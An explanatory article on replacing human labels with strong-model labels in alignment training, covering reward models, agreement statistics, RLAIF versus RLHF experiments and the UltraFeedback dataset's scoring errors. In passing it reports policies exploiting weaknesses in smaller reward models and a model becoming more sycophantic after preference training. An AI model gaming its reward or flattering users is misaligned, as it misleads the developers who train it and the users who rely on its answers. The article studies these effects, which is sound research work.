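# Strong model outputs as substitutes for human labels in AI alignment training

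## How a strong model's labels replace human ones

In alignment training, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and adjust how it handles requests and what it refuses. Most methods depend on labels. A human label is a person's judgement about a model's output, such as which of two answers is better or whether an answer is harmful. Since 2022, developers have increasingly replaced human labels with the same kind of judgement from another AI model, usually a strong one. Such a judgement is a model label, and the model that produces it is the labeller.

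Common labels include pairwise preferences, which record which of two answers to the same prompt is better; scores, which rate a single answer on a scale, say from 1 to 5; and safety tags, which mark an answer or a request as safe or unsafe. The policy, the model whose behaviour developers want to shape, writes far more answers during training than anyone can label. Developers therefore use the labels they have to train a second, usually smaller model, called the evaluator, to predict the label a new answer would get. Evaluators include trained judges, safety classifiers, and reward models, which output a number. An evaluator may supply the reward that the policy is trained to increase, filter the policy's training data, or grade the finished policy.

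### One question along the chain

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, but that political positions can change and the user should check recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

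With model labels, that person's choice becomes the start of a labelling chain. Developers collect a set of such human labels, often small, as the human anchor, which they use to build or check every later step. They then send the labeller the prompt and both answers, ask it to choose, and store its reply as a label. Repeating this for a hundred thousand other prompts takes computing time but no further human attention. The evaluator trains on the stored labels. Finally, the policy writes several answers to each new question, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The policy is then three steps removed from the person who preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and each step only approximates the one before.

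The standard way to turn pairwise preferences into an evaluator is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Training looks for the scoring function that makes this loss as small as possible:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

$n$ is the number of labelled pairs, $x_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $y_{w,i}$ is the answer that won and $y_{l,i}$ is the answer that lost. The evaluator's score for an answer is $r(x, y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first answer wins, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Suppose the evaluator gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer −0.3. The gap is 1.5, the predicted probability of the observed choice is about 82%, and the pair adds 0.20 to the sum. If the two scores were swapped, the pair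 would add 1.70, and training would push the Ramaphosa score up relative to the Zuma score. Adding ten points to every score would not change the sum, because it depends only on the gaps.

The formula treats a verdict from a person and a verdict from GPT-4 the same way, because none of its terms depends on who picked the winner. Nobody can tell from the trained evaluator who or what produced each label, so that information is lost unless developers record it separately.

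Many current evaluators instead write out their reasoning before giving a verdict (generative reward models) or apply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In a common version of the rubric method, described in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. If "names the current president" had a weight of 3 and "mentions that the information may be out of date" a weight of 1, GPT-4's answer would earn 1, the bare name "Ramaphosa" would earn 0.75, and "Jacob Zuma" would earn 0. Some developers skip the evaluator and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

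### From human annotators to model labellers

The first widely known reward models for chat assistants learned from human judgments. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) names OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF work, both from 2022, as the templates for this design. Later in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*. They kept human labels for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they had a model choose between two answers using a short list of written principles, and trained on its choices. The approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and later experiments compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023, researchers began to use GPT-4 as a general judge of chat answers, and the AlpacaFarm project used such judgments to simulate human feedback.

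The most obvious reason to replace human labels with a strong model's is cost. *Many Voices, One Reward* notes that preference annotations can be unavailable or expensive, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for a leading Chinese open-weight model, describes conventional RLHF as dependent on extensive human annotation.

Labelling speed matters more now because training uses answers the policy has just written. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained on 128 prompts at each step, with 16 answers to each. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt. Nvidia instead arranged the answers in a ring and compared each with its neighbour, which took only 16. Each step still required 2,048 comparisons before the policy could be updated, and no annotation team works that fast.

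Consistency is a weaker argument for model labels than it seems. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, and using one model with one fixed instruction removes the differences between annotators. But the model's own labels also vary. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese open-weight model, observes that generative reward models tend to have higher variance than simpler models that output only a score. A judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first, so Nvidia trained its judge on every pair in both orders.

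Strong models can also label data for tasks that most annotators cannot do. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write solutions to 95,164 mathematics problems and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b check them, and kept 545,431 solutions that passed. Few people could follow this material, let alone check half a million solutions. But gpt-oss-120b had reference answers to compare with, and success at that kind of checking is poor evidence that a model can replace people where no reference exists, such as in judging tone or when a caveat becomes tiresome.

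### Who labels what in current training

Technical reports from the past year describe using both human and model labels, with people supplying a shrinking share. Nvidia's reports give the most detail. To build the judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, on HelpSteer3, an open collection of human-annotated preferences; a subset of visitors' votes on the public comparison site LMArena; and synthetic safety examples. The judge then scored everything the policy wrote. Human preferences therefore shaped the judge, but people judged none of the answers that the policy learned from. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data and the same kind of judge.

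By June 2026 the difficulty had shifted to making the judge strong enough. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models, so Nvidia added training data and built a judge on the Ultra model itself. In October *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described using several judges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash verified answers in mathematics and science, which made up 95% of the examples for the model's reasoning specialist. A new version of the Ultra judge scored chat answers by comparing them with those of one fixed model, Google's Gemma 4. The chat training also used "newly collected preference data", which could mean judgments by people or by models.

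In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek gave up conventional reward models altogether. Rules and test cases score whatever they can, and the policy itself judges the rest using rubrics. DeepSeek trains the policy's judging and writing together, and reports that this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Because the policy and the evaluator are the same network, they are likely to share blind spots.

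The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its training data, which shows how much it uses model labels. In the reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3* (2025), about 21,000 of the 105,000 prompts for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model were general chat, and Qwen3 32B, another Alibaba model, scored each answer to these between 0 and 1. Automatic checks handled the rest. For the reasoning model's preference data, the institute had Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B answer 200,000 prompts, and marked the larger model's answer as the winner without any human or model comparing the two. For the non-reasoning version, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs made by that rule, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

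People still contribute to these pipelines, though some have different roles. *GLM-5* combines rules with two kinds of reward model and uses answers written by human experts as style examples, because training on model output alone tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter evaluator on rubrics and verdicts from a stronger model, using existing preference labels only to select which of the stronger model's examples to keep.

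All these reports concern models with downloadable weights, so they don't cover the whole industry. Even for such models, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that developers often only partly document these practices. Model labels are clearly routine in current post-training, but nobody outside the companies can say what share of all labels they make up.

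### Measuring agreement

To find out whether a labeller can stand in for people, researchers usually have both label the same items and measure raw agreement, the share of items on which the two labels match. Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the labels are random. Suppose a tenth of the answers in a batch from a chatbot are unsafe, and two labellers each tag 90% of the answers "safe" at random, without reading them. On average, both will say "safe" on 81% of the answers and "unsafe" on 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

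Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each labeller uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two random taggers score 0. On pairwise preferences, where each position wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.64. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two labellers.

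Krippendorff's alpha equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. It works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, and it can weight disagreements by their size. For example, if disagreement on a five-point scale is the squared difference, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Kappa in its basic form counts both disagreements equally.

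These figures mean little unless we know how often people agree with each other. Suppose that on each comparison, every annotator independently has an 85% chance of siding with the majority view. Two annotators will then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of items. A labeller that always gave the majority view would match any one annotator on 85% of items, which is the highest rate possible, so a labeller at 82% is close to the ceiling. If two annotators agreed on 95% of items, 82% would be a poor result. The example also shows that a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without any superior insight, if it gives the majority view more consistently than they do.

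Accuracy also has to be measured against human labels, and labels that a paper calls "gold" are not always human. Zhang and colleagues made their gold labels by majority vote among three stronger models, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with those models. They also found that a judge's accuracy does not reliably predict how useful it is for training. When the judge gpt-oss-20b rated criteria from 0 to 10 instead of marking them true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings, which spanned medicine and science, yet the policies trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, and the training algorithm learns nothing from a tie. Another model graded the policies, which is a reason for some caution about the seven-of-eight result.

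### The arithmetic of two links

Agreement figures usually compare two sets of judgments at a time. A developer may know that the labeller matches people on 82% of binary items and that the evaluator matches the labeller on 90%, but want to know how often the evaluator matches people.

Take 1,000 items. The labeller gives the human answer on 820 and the wrong one on 180. If the evaluator's departures from the labeller fall evenly over all the items, it follows the labeller on 738 of the 820, and these are right. It also departs from the labeller on 18 of the 180. With only two possible labels, to depart from a wrong one is to land on the right one, so these 18 count as well:

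0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.10 = 75.6%

The evenness is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The evaluator disagrees with the labeller on 100 items. If all 100 are among the 820 that the labeller got right, the evaluator matches people on only 720. If all 100 are among the labeller's 180 mistakes, every disagreement is a correction and the total rises to 920. The two published figures are compatible with anything from 72% to 92% agreement with people, so the evaluator could be clearly worse than its labeller or clearly better. Only a direct comparison of the evaluator with human labels can determine its actual agreement.

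This arithmetic does not apply to the last link, from evaluator to policy. Training steers the policy towards whatever answers the evaluator overrates (over-optimisation), so the evaluator errors that matter there are the ones the policy learns to exploit.

### Random slips and learned mistakes

Where the evaluator's departures fall depends largely on the kind of mistakes the labeller makes. In the earlier example of factual questions like the one about South Africa, each question has one correct and one outdated answer, and the labeller picks the correct one 82% of the time.

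Suppose first that the labeller's mistakes are random, unrelated to the question or the answers. An evaluator that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on many such pairs will learn a score gap between correct and outdated answers at which the predicted probability equals the observed frequency, 82%. That gap is log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. The mistakes narrow the gap, but they average out, so the evaluator still scores the correct answer higher on every pair. It therefore agrees with people on all of them, which the labeller does not.

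Now suppose the labeller errs systematically, picking the outdated answer whenever that answer is long and carefully hedged and the correct one is a bare name. Say this happens on 18% of pairs. Length and hedging are easy to detect, so the evaluator can learn this error too. It will then agree with the labeller on every pair but with people on 82%, and another million labels from the same source will only reinforce the error. The PRISM example shows how easily such an error could arise. GPT-4's winning answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than its rival, and the label does not record which of these qualities made it win.

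A developer who looked only at agreement between the evaluator and the labeller would see 82% in the first case and 100% in the second, and would choose the wrong evaluator.

Both cases are idealised, but the statistics of teacher and student models support the contrast. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, note that a student trained on a teacher's outputs can outperform one trained on the original data, because the teacher smooths away noise. They also prove that in one class of models, where the teacher has a fixed bias and the student works on a different mix of inputs, a student that copies the teacher keeps a constant error however much data it gets. Their experiments cover curve fitting and image classification, not preference labels for language models, though nothing in the mechanism is specific to images.

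Preference data can be systematically biased even without a labeller. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers*, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the preference stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the pairs made by a rule that always preferred the stronger model's response.

A common precaution is to ask several labellers and keep only the items on which they agree, as *CriticGen* (2026) does with the scores that train its evaluator. This removes many random errors but keeps any preference that all the labellers share, and models that learned from similar text, and sometimes from each other, may share many. Yamamoto and Wainwright's remedy is to have the teacher estimate the student's errors instead of having the student copy the teacher. In their setting this removes the constant error,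 but the teacher can estimate those errors only on examples whose true responses are known, which in a labelling chain are the human-labelled examples that anchor it.

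## RLAIF against RLHF: model labels and human labels compared in training

The most direct way to learn how much a labeller's mistakes harm the trained policy is to train two policies in the same way, one on human labels and one on model labels, and ask people which they prefer. Constitutional AI didn't answer this question because its reward model learned from a mixture of the two. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran the comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first version released in 2023) and found that raters liked the two policies about equally.

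### The Google experiment

The experiment covered three tasks. In summarisation, the policy condensed Reddit posts. In helpful dialogue, it had to be informative and honest, and in harmless dialogue, it had to answer safely when a conversation invited harm. Each task used answer pairs that people had already compared, with 92,000 pairs from OpenAI for summarisation and over 40,000 from Anthropic for each kind of dialogue. The RLHF arm used the human labels. For the RLAIF arm, PaLM 2 Large, the largest model in Google's then-current family, relabelled the same pairs. The policies and evaluators all started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

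The labeller's prompt contained an instruction, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". The team then recorded the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. In some versions, the model first generated reasoning, and the team added this to the prompt before asking for a choice. They tried up to eleven prompts per task on a few thousand human-labelled pairs and kept the one that best matched the human labels. Detailed instructions plus reasoning worked best for summarisation, short instructions plus reasoning for helpfulness, and short instructions with two worked examples for harmlessness.

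The team checked for position bias by swapping the order of the two summaries. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The Extra-Small version did so on 56%, nearly always the second. The team therefore queried every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If the labeller gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

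The RLAIF evaluator learned from these fractional labels, whereas a human label names only a winner. Let $p$ be the labeller's averaged probability that the first answer is better, and $\Delta$ the evaluator's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. One pair then adds

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

to the loss. With $p = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry loss of the previous section. With $p = 0.6$ it is smallest when the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so a hesitant label teaches the evaluator that the two answers are nearly level. Reinforcement learning then raised the policy's scores under the evaluator, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

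### What the human raters preferred

Three raters judged each of about 2,000 items. For summarisation and helpfulness, they ranked the policies' answers without ties, which gave a win rate for every pair of policies. For harmlessness, where many answers were equally safe, they marked each answer harmless or harmful.

| Human judgement | Raw | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation: RLAIF beats starting model | 71% | 59% |
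| Summarisation: RLHF beats starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summarisation: RLAIF beats RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF beats starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF beats starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF beats RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

Length can sway raters, and both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model (just over 160 characters, against 132). For the right-hand column, Lee and colleagues modelled how winning depends on relative length and predicted the result at equal length. This adjustment removes much of the gain on summarisation but barely changes how the two kinds of label compare. On the first two tasks, the team found no statistically significant difference between RLAIF and RLHF, though this doesn't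 show that they are equal. On harmlessness, the policy trained on model labels did significantly better.

The design isolates the effect of the label source well, because both arms used the same answer pairs, evaluator size and training algorithm, with one small difference in how the summarisation evaluators were initialised. But the model replaced people only in labelling the answer pairs. People had written the Reddit summaries on which the summarisation model was first trained, their labels determined which prompt the labeller got, and they judged the finished policies. A model also influenced the RLHF arm, because the team chose which saved version of each policy to show raters by having a language model compare the candidates with the starting model, then looking over a dozen examples themselves. This may have made the two chosen policies more similar.

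With its best prompts, the AI labeller agreed with human labels on 78.0% of pairs for summarisation, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Human annotators had agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of the summarisation data. This comparison probably favours the AI labeller, because the team tested it only on summarisation pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

Evaluators trained on model labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels: 74.2% against 79.3% for summarisation, 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with them performed as well or better, which is hard to explain. Within the RLAIF arm, labels from a plain prompt produced a more accurate summarisation evaluator (77.9%) than labels from a detailed prompt (74.2%), but raters preferred the policy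 from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. The detailed prompt's labels had agreed with people slightly more often, on 78.0% of pairs against 76.1%. This comparison covers only one pair of policies, but *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), which used the Google method as a baseline, also found that noise in model labels substantially affects the policy.

### Rewards straight from the labeller

An evaluator can go stale during training, because the policy drifts away from the kind of answer on which the evaluator learned. In direct-RLAIF, Lee and colleagues did without the evaluator. An off-the-shelf model rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

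$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

A model split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. The team then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1.

The team used the Extra-Small model as the rater to save computing. Human raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 74% of the time on summarisation and 66% on helpfulness, where the rater and the starting policy were the same model. To test the effect of omitting the evaluator, the team also trained a summarisation policy in the usual way, with an evaluator trained on the Extra-Small model's labels. Human raters preferred the direct version to this one 60% of the time, or 56% after the length adjustment, so training an evaluator to copy the labeller had apparently made the policy worse.

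Further training can still make a judge a better source of reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared trained and off-the-shelf judges of 4 billion parameters, each rewarding a policy of the same size. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy's Elo rating (the scale used to rank chess players) peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one. When the judges reasoned first, the policy rewarded by the trained judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the one rewarded by the untrained judge was at 542. These are "Gold" ratings, which may not be human ratings, so they can't be compared with Google's win rates.

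### Accuracy by kind of question

Google's tasks mostly lacked a single right answer. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from Tencent, used a wider mix. GPT-3.5 labelled answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, and people checked 500 pairs from each main category. Excluding ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with them on 59% of pairs across all categories. Agreement was 78% in open question answering and 56% in mathematics, but only 48% in multiple choice, which is no better than chance. GPT-3.5 tended to favour detail and style even when the answer was wrong. A reward model trained on its labels predicted held-out GPT-3.5 labels with 85% accuracy, well above the 59% agreement between GPT-3.5 and people.

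Li and colleagues compared their RLAIF policy with its starting model and had no policy trained on human labels. On 240 prompts, raters chose which answer they preferred and judged whether each answer was satisfactory. The trained policy had a preference win ratio of 58%, but raters found 58.3% of its answers satisfactory, compared with 62.9% for the starting model. That is 11 fewer satisfactory answers, and the gap grew to 20 with further training.

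The raters' examples help explain this result. When asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both models correctly answered $28.75, but raters preferred the trained policy's answer, which also showed the working. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the policy added a commentary that misdescribed the poem, and raters marked the answer unsatisfactory. GPT-3.5 had favoured elaboration, which gave the policy more chances to make mistakes.

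The remedy was to have GPT-3.5 check answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions against a reference before judging them. Any correct answer ranked above any wrong one, and the model's own preferences were used only to rank the correct answers. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. A policy trained on these labels and extra safety examples gave satisfactory answers to 65% of prompts, and its win ratio was still 57%. Satisfaction on multiple choice rose to 75%, from 55% under basic RLAIF, but on mathematics it stayed at 25% because better labels did not give the policy an ability it lacked.

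GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and current labellers are much better at mathematics, so the weak categories will have changed. The kind of error is less likely to change. The survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and of AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. Tencent's labeller fits that description of AI feedback.

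### Scores and side-by-side choices

Tencent's two measures diverged partly because they require different judgments. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared such formats by having people and GPT-3.5 score single answers from 1 to 7 and separately choose the better of two. The scores did not imply the same choice in 59% of 500 comparisons by people and 58% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5.

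Most of those mismatches involve a tie in one of the two formats. Outright reversals, where the scores favoured one answer and the direct choice favoured the other, made up only 14% of the human comparisons and 9% of GPT-3.5's. In one mismatch, annotators who saw both answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored each answer separately marked the denser one down for straying from the instructions.

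The evaluation format also affected which training looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one evaluator on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its scores, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same model. When people compared the picked answers side by side with those of an older OpenAI model, the choice-based evaluator raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the score-based one raised it to 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-based evaluator and 5.0 for the score-based one. In the main Google comparison, both arms learned from choices, so neither had this advantage. But its finding of parity for summarisation and helpfulness rests on side-by-side comparison, which in Tencent's case missed a fall in satisfactory answers.

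### Comparisons with newer labellers

Parity between RLAIF and RLHF is less settled for current model labellers than their wide use suggests. None of the following comparisons from 2026 repeats the full Google design, in which researchers varied only the labels, trained policies on them, and had people judge the policies.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) came closest to changing only the labels. The researchers took 155,577 pairs of answers that visitors to the comparison site Arena had voted on, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge them again. Its choices matched the votes on 68% of pairs. A small reward model trained on 45,000 human votes had a lower error on held-out preferences than one trained on 110,000 Gemini labels. However, the researchers trained no policies, and Google's less accurate evaluators had produced equally good policies.

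In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained policies on human and synthetic data and compared the results at equal budgets. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents, so for helpfulness $1,000 bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. On three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget up to $1,000. With 10,000 human comparisons, costing $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. It never caught up on summarisation, where Llama-3.1-8B beat the reference summaries 59% of the time with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

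The study is good evidence about budgets but weaker evidence about labels, because a small model also wrote the synthetic prompts and answers, and Qwen3-32B supplied only the verdicts. The win rates come from another model, gpt-oss-20b, acting as judge. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task, but on summarisation they agreed with each other on only 60% (a kappa of 0.21), which is a weak standard for validating any judge. The judge's instructions for summarisation also put format and conciseness first, which may have helped the policies trained on synthetic data. Their summaries averaged 92 tokens, against 213 for those of the policies trained on human data.

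Banerjee and colleagues' results do match Google's on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. Lee and colleagues at Google found no meaningful improvement from either kind of label after adjusting for length. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, policies trained on SHP's preferences did worse than the untrained model in all three families. Reddit scores also reflect jokes, visibility and the habits of a forum, so a study that used such data as its human labels could find that model labels do as well or better without showing much about how they compare with careful human labels.

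*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) had people judge the policies, but its labels came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, rather than from a strong model's verdicts. Four annotators compared policies trained on these labels with policies trained on 50,000 original human labels. In one test with DPO, the probe-labelled policy won 22% of comparisons and lost 61%. With IPO, a related training method, it won more comparisons than it lost. Each result is based on roughly 40 pairs of answers.

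## UltraFeedback: a dataset labelled by GPT-4 and the evaluators trained on it

The human preference data that Google relabelled covered only summaries and two kinds of dialogue. Developers of open models wanted labels for general chat, and from late 2023 many took them from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 supplied every score. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the dataset, the evaluator they trained on it and how often GPT-4 agreed with people. They also published the answers, scores and GPT-4's written reasons, so outsiders could check the labels, and some found problems.

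### How GPT-4 scored the answers

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 instructions from six public collections, including every question in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction, producing 255,864 answers in total. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It included several sizes of the same model family, so that a family's style would appear in both good and bad answers and an evaluator could not judge answers by that style.

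GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing doubt where it is due) and helpfulness. The prompt defined each score and required a written rationale. The team had GPT-4 score all four answers to an instruction together to keep its standard consistent. In a separate request, GPT-4 saw one answer at a time, wrote a critique of it and gave it an overall score of up to 10. Each answer therefore has two grades from GPT-4, the average of its four aspect scores and the overall score.

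GPT-4 was also in the pool of 17, so it probably graded one of its own answers in about a quarter of the sets.

### UltraRM on four human-labelled test sets

UltraRM is a 13-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 2. The team trained one version on UltraFeedback's aspect scores alone and another on those scores plus three datasets of human preferences: Anthropic's helpful dialogues, OpenAI's summaries and the Reddit-based SHP. A third version used the same mixture but with UltraFeedback's overall scores in place of its aspect scores. The table shows the percentage of human-labelled pairs on which each version scored the preferred answer higher.

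| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI summaries | SHP | WebGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 66.7 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback and human datasets | 71.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| The same, with overall scores | 71.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 62.0 | 69.9 |

Adding human data raised UltraRM's average by 4.2 points, but almost all of the gain came from the three test sets that share a source with the added data. The gain was only 0.1 points on WebGPT, a set of question-answering comparisons that no version was trained on. UltraRM seems to have learned what the annotators of the human datasets liked without getting better at predicting people's preferences in general, although one unseen test set is weak evidence for that.

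The version trained on overall scores did 3 points worse on WebGPT. Cui and colleagues suggest that grading each aspect separately is more precise, or that GPT-4 is more consistent when it grades four answers at once. The two scoring methods differ in both respects, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

UltraRM also improved the answers of the team's chat model, UltraLM-13B. Sampling 16 answers and keeping the one UltraRM scored highest raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% to 91.5%. Reinforcement learning with UltraRM as the reward model raised UltraLM's average win rate on three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%. However, GPT-4 judged all of these comparisons, so any bias in its judgments would have affected both the training and the results.

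### GPT-4 and three annotators

To check GPT-4 against people, the team had three students compare 400 pairs of answers and mark each as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with individual students on 59.7% of pairs on average, while the students agreed with each other on 54.7% to 58.1%. If chance agreement is a third, as the team assumes, kappa is about 0.40 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for the students. With agreement this low, many pairs may have no single right label.

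GPT-4's agreement rose to 68.6% when measured against the majority vote of the three students. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences better than individual ones, though consistency alone could produce this pattern. The students' own agreement with the majority was lower, at 60.3% to 63.3%, but each student was compared with the majority of the other two students and GPT-4, so the two figures are measured against different majorities. Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback. The rest came from the chat tests, so this mostly tests GPT-4 as a grader of finished policies.

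GPT-4 and the students gave the trained policy similar average win rates, but largely because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the 266 test pairs where the students had a majority view, the average was 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from the students. GPT-4's win rate for the policy was higher than the students' on the UltraChat test (61.0% against 46.3%) and lower on Evol-Instruct (57.1% against 68.1%). On reasoning questions, GPT-4 counted too many losses. The team asked another expert to work out the correct answers, and the resulting win rates closely matched the students'.

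### From scores to pairs

UltraFeedback had its widest influence through Zephyr-7B-beta, a small chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023. Its developers trained it with DPO, which requires pairs of answers. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the answer with the highest GPT-4 score became the "chosen" one, and a random pick from the other three became the "rejected" one. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that the resulting dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, has 61,100 training pairs. Zephyr was the first DPO model to attract wide attention, and *RLHF progress*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, reports that the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 copied its training settings.

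The conversion discards most of what GPT-4 recorded. It treats a pair scored 9 and 8.5 the same as a pair scored 9 and 2, whereas Google's fractional labels preserved the difference between uncertain and confident judgments. It also drops the four aspects. And because the rule always takes the top score, an answer that GPT-4 scored far too high will almost certainly become the example to imitate.

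### The misrecorded scores

Argilla, a data annotation company, discovered this in late 2023 while studying UltraFeedback as part of its work on distilabel, a tool for working with AI feedback. It sorted the chosen answers by score in its data browsing tool and found that many of those at the top were bad. It then displayed GPT-4's critiques beside the scores and found harshly negative critiques next to an overall score of 10. GPT-4 had correctly judged these answers to be poor, so the error was in the recorded score.

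Argilla quickly found hundreds of such cases and reported the bug to the UltraFeedback team and the Zephyr team. It later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. If each is one answer, that is 0.8% of all the answers in UltraFeedback, but the effect on the pairs is larger. If four answers deserve 8, 7, 6 and 1, and the 1 is recorded as a 10, the worst answer becomes the chosen one, and the rejected answer is better whichever of the other three the rule picks. With one such answer per instruction, 2,000 errors would reverse about 3% of the pairs. An equally large error in the other direction would usually have done less damage, since a good answer recorded as a 1 can just no longer be ranked first.

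Without waiting for corrected scores, Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four aspect scores, and the chosen answer changed in about half of the sets. The misrecorded scores can account for only a few percentage points of that. The rest comes from GPT-4 ranking the same answers differently when it scored them together by aspect and when it scored them one at a time overall. Two random picks from four answers would match 25% of the time, so a match of about 50% is low for a single labeller. Bansal and colleagues had found similar conflicts between GPT-3.5's scores and its direct choices.

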